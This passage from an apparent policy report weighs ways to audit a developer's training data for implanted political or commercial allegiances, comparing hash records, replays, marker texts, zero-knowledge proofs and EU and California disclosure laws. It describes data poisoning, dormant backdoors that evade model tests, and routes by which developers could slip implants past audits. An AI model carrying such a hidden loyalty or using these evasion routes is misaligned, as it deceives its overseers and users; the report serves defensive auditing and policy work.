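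The guarantee does not cover missed detections. A developer's quality filter may remove the markers, as Nvidia's classifier would have done in this study, so a model that fails to produce the response may still have trained on the rest of the data. Someone other than the developer also has to plant the markers before training. Publishers, data vendors and labelling companies could do this, but not for the final conversations in the ten-dataset handover, because the developer wrote those itself.

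### What a zero-knowledge proof would cost

Retraining requires the developer to show its data and weights to somebody. A zero-knowledge proof of training would avoid this. The developer commits to the data and the model with hashes or similar codes, then produces a mathematical proof that training on this data with the declared procedure gives this model. The auditor can check the proof without seeing the data or the model. But the procedure has to be public, as *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out, and many developers consider theirs a trade secret.

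*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system that lets auditors ask questions about data they can't see. For example, an auditor might ask how many documents mention Acme and receive a number with a proof that it is correct. This would be useful for data that a developer can't export, such as licensed books or private conversations.

Checking a proof takes seconds or less, but producing one is extremely slow. Xia and colleagues give these figures as of November 2026:

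- Proving one step of LoRA fine-tuning took two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. The system's developers put this at about 1,000 times as long as the step itself.
- When Xia and colleagues measured the same system on a 7-billion-parameter model, proving a step took 5,000 to 11,000 times as long as running it, depending on the length of the text.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports a faster time of 17 to 31 seconds per step, but Xia and colleagues don't give a model size for it, so the two systems are hard to compare.

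Proving 10,000 fine-tuning steps at four minutes each would take one GPU about four weeks, which is feasible for an important model. Pretraining would take far more computation to prove because it changes all of the weights rather than a small add-on. Even if the factor stayed at 1,000, proving a run the size of Tice and colleagues' would take 20 million GPU-hours, or $60 million at $3 an hour, and their model had only 6.9 billion parameters.

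Proofs that need less computation establish less. *ZKPROV* (2025) ties a model to approved datasets but does not prove how it was trained. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves how well a model predicts texts that the auditor chooses only after the developer has committed to the weights. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the measured parts of the calculation took 131 seconds. An auditor could use this method to compare how a confidential model treats Acme and its rivals, but it would not show which data caused any difference.

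Xia and colleagues suggest that developers commit to their work throughout training and prove only the steps that an auditor later picks at random. Like Liu and Sharma's replays, this would usually miss tampering confined to a few steps. It still seems the most realistic use of these proofs for now.

### Which check catches what

All of these checks are weakest against false labels. A hash covers a dataset's label as well as its text, so auditors can detect if the developer changes either one later. But a label such as "written by a contractor's staff" may already be false when the hash is made. Even a perfect proof of training would show only that the developer used that file. To discover a false label, auditors still need someone who knows where the text came from.

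In the table, omission means leaving a whole dataset out of the handover, and substitution means handing over altered files or files the developer never used. Undisclosed additions are small amounts of extra text mixed into the declared training.

| Check | Omission | Substitution | Mislabelling | Undisclosed additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash tree dated before training | Yes, if the dataset was in the tree | Altered files, but not unused ones | No | No |
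| Write-once storage and change log | Yes, if the dataset entered the storage | Shows edits made after storage began | Gives outsiders a specific claim to check | No |
| Memorisation across checkpoints | No | Yes, down to about 5% of a segment | No | No |
| Partial retraining | Yes, if the auditor tests that part of the run | Yes, if the effect exceeds the noise | No | Detected at 3% to 5% of a segment |
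| Log of every update with 1% replayed | Yes, if logging covered the whole run | Yes, if it affected many updates | No | 92% chance for 250 updates, 1% for one |
| Membership inference | Only with a copy of the data | Weak evidence that data went unused | No | No |
| Marker texts | Yes, if a supplier planted them | Weak evidence that data went unused | Can reveal the true supplier | Only if the text contains markers |
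| Zero-knowledge proof of every step | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, but too expensive for pretraining |

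## Is mandatory training-data disclosure worth demanding?

Most of these checks depend on something the developer does before or during training, such as registering a hash of the corpus or keeping checkpoints. A developer with an allegiance to hide is unlikely to do this voluntarily, so a law would have to require it. The European Union and California already have laws on disclosing training data, but these are meant mainly to help copyright holders, customers and the general public, and they offer little to an auditor looking for a hidden allegiance.

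### The European summary

Under Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of the content they used for training. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027. The AI Office could not enforce the duty until 2 August 2026, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. It can now fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

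The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) gives providers a form that covers every stage of training, including the last ones, but requires little detail about each. Providers report the amount of text by ticking one of three boxes, and the middle box runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. They must name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type. A developer that used 10 trillion tokens of public text could leave any dataset smaller than 300 billion tokens unnamed, including one as large as the whole example corpus, which has 260 billion.

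So the disclosure would not reveal 250 planted documents. It would not reveal ten copies of the party newspaper either, because the Commission decided not to require the exact mix of sources, partly to protect trade secrets. Providers must list the largest 10% of the web domains they crawled themselves, but domains are ranked by how much text was collected, not by how often the text was used in training. A developer that had licensed the newspaper would only have to tick one box for licensed data and another for text.

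Labels from human raters belong under "other sources", which need only a general description. If an AI model did the rating, the provider should name the model but can keep the rating prompt private, even though one sentence in that prompt could bias every label.

The AI Office can learn more in private. The Act requires most providers to keep technical documentation on how they obtained, selected and filtered their data. The Office can request this and any other information it needs to judge compliance. It can also evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so. But the Commission says that when the Office supervises the summaries, it will not check whether particular content went into a model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervise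 general-purpose models by 2030.

### What OpenAI disclosed

No leading developer had published a summary by January 2026. That month, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) graded five documents from other developers on up to 242 points each. A high grade means that a provider filled in the form well, but not necessarily that it revealed much. The form required little detail from Bria AI because its model used only licensed data, but the company still got an A for usefulness.

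The threat of fines seems to have had some effect. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, three days before enforcement began. The company's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September, the day before that model went on sale in the EU.

OpenAI's seven-page summary for GPT-6 Astra reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text and names one large public dataset, Common Crawl. The form calls for a list of web domains, but the summary gives only types of site, such as patent repositories and government resources. It describes private third-party data as covering "a diverse set of domains and contexts". It says that OpenAI and its vendors create data to improve the model at various tasks, but doesn't name the vendors or mention preference labels.

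An auditor would get one real lead from OpenAI's summary, which names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources of synthetic data, along with some unnamed specialised models. Hidden traits pass most easily between related models, so the text these models wrote would be a sensible place to start. OpenAI also says that its description applies to all later releases in the model's lifecycle. A later release could include training done after OpenAI wrote the summary, though the Commission expects providers to update a summary when they train a model further.

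### California and the xAI case

California's AB 2013 has required developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training data since 1 January 2026. The amended text, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*, lists twelve topics, some of which go further on paper than the EU form. Developers must describe the types of labels in their datasets, say whether and why they cleaned or modified the data, and give the dates when they first used it. However, the law exempts national security or defence systems that only federal bodies can use, where a secret loyalty might do the most harm.

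An earlier draft of California's disclosure law would have required a description of each dataset. According to the law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup, legislators softened this requirement because a developer's selection of datasets might be a trade secret. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* shows how general a disclosure under the softened requirement can be. It covers all of the company's systems in five short paragraphs, gives the size of the datasets as "trillions of tokens" and mentions human trainers but no types of label. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes Anthropic's first disclosure as similarly broad.

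Even this was too much for xAI, which sued California in December 2025. It argues that the law compels it to speak, takes its trade secrets without compensation and is too vague to follow. Goodwin (2026) reports that the company objects to naming any source "beyond the Internet writ large". A federal judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), the judge found that xAI had relied on generalisations and hypothetical examples. An appeals court heard the case on 18 November. It had not ruled by 28 November, and the law remained in force, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

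Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad free-speech ruling could also threaten AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, though a lawyer on California's side expects the state to win. A requirement to show data to a confidential auditor might survive a ruling against public summaries, since the developer would not have to tell the public anything. But xAI's property argument could apply to both requirements.

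### Neutrality as a condition of sale

The US federal government has addressed political bias in language models through its purchasing rules. Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed in July 2025, directs agencies to buy only models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the second, developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. This comes close to a ban on implanted allegiance to a party. But the order lets vendors show their neutrality with documents such as system prompts, specifications and test results, and it directs agencies to avoid requiring model weights or other sensitive technical data where practicable.

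With good tests, an agency could detect a broad slant in a model. But without the training data, it could not search for planted documents, and a backdoor could stay dormant throughout the tests. An evaluator's legal right to test a model does not include access to its training data unless the law grants that too.

| Rule | 250 planted documents | A newspaper used ten times | Biased labels |
|---|---|---|---|
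| EU public summary | No | No | No |
| EU information requests | Only if the Office asks for the data and searches it | Yes, if the Office asks for the mixture weights | Possibly, if the Office asks for labels and rater instructions |
| California's AB 2013 | No | No | Reveals the types of labels, not the bias |
| US purchasing order | No | Only through a slant in the answers | Only through a slant in the answers |

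China's rules do require people to read samples of the corpus, though far too few to find a rare implant.

### How much outsiders have seen

As far as published accounts show, outside evaluators have seen very little of the training data behind leading commercial models. Researchers who search training data for hidden behaviour usually work with open corpora or datasets they made themselves. In Marks and colleagues' 2025 auditing game, the only team from outside Anthropic was also the only one without access to the training data. At least eight of the 13 companies in Wan and colleagues' index got no credit for giving a third party direct access to their data. Wilson Sonsini writes that the AI Office spent its first year receiving information from providers and discussing compliance with them, neither of which amounts to searching a corpus.

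Copyright lawyers have had better access than safety evaluators. In 2024, OpenAI let lawyers and experts for The New York Times and the Daily News search its training data on virtual machines that it provided. In November, the newspapers' lawyers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased a week of the newspapers' search work, apparently by accident. OpenAI disputed this account. The case shows that a developer can open its data to a hostile outsider without publishing it, and that the outsider should control the machines.

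### Davidson's three plans

Tom Davidson's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (Forethought, 2026), which he describes as a rough research note, gives the most developed argument for tracking training data. He imagines a red team that tries to poison a model and a blue team that tries to catch the attack, in companies at three levels of security.

Under Plan C, the company audits its finished model but can't reliably stop someone from replacing the model its customers use. Davidson suspected in January 2026 that leading AI companies were in this position. Searching the official training data would be little help if someone replaced the model.

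Under Plan B, the company also prevents swaps, so the attacker has to corrupt the model during its official training. The blue team can test the finished model but has no complete record of what it was trained on. Davidson expects this to be insufficient in the end and would accept it only as a temporary measure.

Plan A adds a tamper-proof record of all the training data, so an attacker can no longer slip in untracked data. The company can filter out poisoned examples before training, and auditors can use the saved data to decide what to test afterwards. Davidson thinks this gives the blue team a strong advantage. He thinks companies will more likely than not have adopted Plan A by the time poisoning could be catastrophic, because AI systems could do much of the engineering.

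He would nevertheless give about 55% of additional research effort to Plan B, 40% to Plan A and 5% to Plan C. If superhuman AI arrives within a few years, companies will probably still be at Plan B, where the risk is higher. He gives Plan C so little because better machine learning can't fix a pure security problem.

The claim about Plan A is a reasoned judgement, and nobody has yet run the red-team contest that would test it. The closest evidence probably comes from Egler and colleagues, whose auditing agent did far better when it read the data than when it questioned the models. Davidson recognises that harmless-looking data could defeat the blue team even under Plan A. He suggests that companies be especially cautious with data generated midway through training and use it only if they have tracked and vetted its source.

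A larger difficulty is that the attackers Davidson considers are foreign hackers, rogue employees and misaligned AI systems, while the company is the defender and wants accurate records. If the company's leaders are the attackers, they also control the tamper-proof record, and it protects nobody unless someone else holds a copy. So Davidson's argument supports a duty to record everything, and the danger from leaders is a reason to store the record outside the company, but neither is a reason to publish it.

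### Five possible demands

A law could require any of the following. The costs use the Gemini price from the search calculations, 10 cents per million tokens.

| Demand | Detection | Deterrence | Cost | Easiest evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Almost none | Slight | Low | Write in general terms |
| Full corpus in a secure room | Good if the auditor has a lead, poor otherwise | Strong | About $10 million to screen 100 trillion tokens | Leave out a dataset |
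| Post-training data and labels only | Good for blatant examples and strong label bias | Moderate | Thousands of dollars in computing | Put the implant in an earlier stage |
| Provenance of synthetic data | Tells auditors which sources to test | Moderate | Low if records start early | Give a false source |
| Sealed, hashed copy | None until someone opens it | Potentially strong | Storage and legal protection | Leave data out before sealing |

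A public summary has some value because it puts the developer's account on record. In the ten-dataset handover, the developer claimed that a contractor's staff had written business advice that the developer's own earlier model had generated. The EU form requires providers to declare synthetic data from their own models, even unreleased ones, so this claim would break the law. A regulator could punish the false statement without proving what the advice did to the model. That could matter in the United States, where Banerjee and Aarne know of no case that tests whether computer-crime law covers authorised employees who subvert a model. The same uncertainty may apply to executives.

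Access to the full corpus in a secure room gives auditors the most information, and they need it to find pretraining documents or compare the data mix with a reference corpus. But a routine search is unlikely to find a rare implant for an unknown principal. Much of the $10 million would go toward reading harmless web pages, before paying anyone to examine the false alarms.

The post-training data is much cheaper to read. If Olmo 3's 2.27 million example conversations averaged 10,000 tokens each, a language model could read them all for about $2,300. A law limited to post-training would give developers a reason to move an implant slightly earlier, so it should also cover midtraining. For Olmo 3, that would add 100 billion tokens and about $10,000. Many of the strongest effects in the experiments came from midtraining and post-training.

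Records of where synthetic data came from are a useful addition, and Banerjee and Aarne call them critical for preventing traits from transferring between related models. But the developer can lie about which model wrote a text.

Under the last demand, the developer deposits an encrypted copy of the training data with an independent body and registers its hashes before each training run. Nobody reads the copy unless a court or regulator finds good reason. This gives up early detection, and if a loyalty helps someone seize power, the investigation might come too late. For lesser harms, the delay has an advantage. Investigators would probably open the copy after seeing suspicious behaviour, and having a principal to search for can make the search far shorter.

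A sealed copy could also deter a developer that can defeat every detector available today, because investigators may examine it years later with better detectors. Suppose there is a 5% chance of an investigation each year, and each investigation has a 50% chance of finding the implant. The chance of exposure over ten years is then about 20%. That risk would probably matter to a company biasing its assistant towards its own products, though someone planning to control a government within two years might ignore it.

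Storage is affordable. At $5 per terabyte per month, keeping Olmo 3's 24 terabytes of pretraining text would cost $120 a month, and keeping a million hours of video at one gigabyte per hour would cost about $5,000. The legal risks of keeping the copy would cost a leading developer much more than the storage.

The best combination seems to be a sealed copy of all the training data, with records of its sources, and a confidential review of the data from later training stages before release. Investigators would open the rest in a secure room if they had a reason. Banerjee and Aarne limit their proposals to the most advanced models to avoid burdening smaller developers, and a mandate could do the same.

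### Secrets, copyright and privacy

In its complaint, xAI calls datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It argues that even a partial list of sources could tell rivals what to collect, which is plausible because developers spend heavily on finding good data. This is a stronger argument against publishing mixture weights than against showing them to an auditor who is bound to secrecy. A company could also deposit a sealed copy, which would reveal nothing until someone opened it, though the company would still have to trust whoever holds it.

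Copyright is harder to deal with. A complete copy of the corpus would also show everything the developer copied, and publishers would ask courts for access to it. Developers would therefore have a reason to oppose the mandate that has nothing to do with hidden loyalties. Legislators could bar the use of the copy in copyright cases, but that would protect developers who had broken the law, and publishers would reasonably object. Legislators could instead keep the ordinary rules of evidence and accept that developers will fight the mandate harder.

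Privacy is the best reason to limit access to post-training data. OpenAI says that it may train on people's conversations with ChatGPT and Codex, depending on their settings, so the data most worth searching can include some of the most personal. A sealed copy would also preserve conversations that users later ask the company to delete. The depositary could delete such a conversation and keep its hash and a dated record of the request, though a dishonest developer might file false requests.

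### Could disclosure help attackers?

Outsiders who know what a filter removes can write text that gets past it. If a company published its filtered corpus, they could compare it with the public crawl and work out much of what the filter removes. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want companies to keep their filters secret, even from many of their own staff. They acknowledge that this secrecy lowers productivity and concentrates power among the few researchers who know how the whole system works.

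That concentration is dangerous if those few are the suspects. An auditor investigating a company's leaders has to see the filters, while keeping some detection methods from the company. Davidson likewise suggests that companies restrict knowledge of how their audits work if attackers could otherwise practise against them. A confidential review can give the auditor access to the filters and keep the detection methods secret, but a public corpus helps attackers as well as honest researchers.

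### Would a clean result mislead people?

An audit that finds nothing may be worse than no audit if people mistake it for proof of innocence. Suppose one model in 100 has an implanted allegiance, and a search finds 30% of implants and never accuses an innocent developer. A clean result lowers the probability of an allegiance only from 1% to about 0.7%, so a minister who took it as certifying the model's loyalty would be badly misinformed.

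Auditors can reduce this danger by reporting which data they searched and what kinds of implant their methods could detect. They should probably not issue a certificate. The search still exposes 30% of guilty developers in this example, so it can be a useful deterrent even though a customer learns very little from a clean result.

### Should the effort go into testing the model?

Many of the people who could audit training data could test finished models instead. A model test doesn't depend on the developer handing over all its training data, and it can detect an allegiance whether it came from documents, labels or a direct change to the weights. With its best tool, the investigator in *AuditBench* succeeded in more than half of its audits without any training data. Davidson thought in January 2026 that existing black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty, though he expected this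 to change as models got better at hiding things.

Lamerton and Roger's results suggest that he was too optimistic, at least about narrow loyalties, because their questions revealed nothing unless the auditor knew the politician's name. Banerjee and Aarne also expect black-box tests to miss many backdoors and loyalties, and they recommend combining white-box tests with audits of the training data.

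Customers can also protect themselves without knowing whether a model is loyal to someone. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy models from several developers and use them to check one another's work. If a ministry's assistant keeps recommending Acme, a model from another developer could review the bids. This costs little and works against some allegiances that nobody could find in the data. It fails if the models share a bias, perhaps because their developers trained them on the same web pages, or if one model acts before another can check it.

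Most auditors with a fixed budget should therefore test the model first. The case for keeping a sealed copy of the training data is still as strong, since the copy costs auditors almost nothing until they need it. They can test a model as long as it exists, but nobody can be sure of reconstructing its training data after the developer has deleted it.
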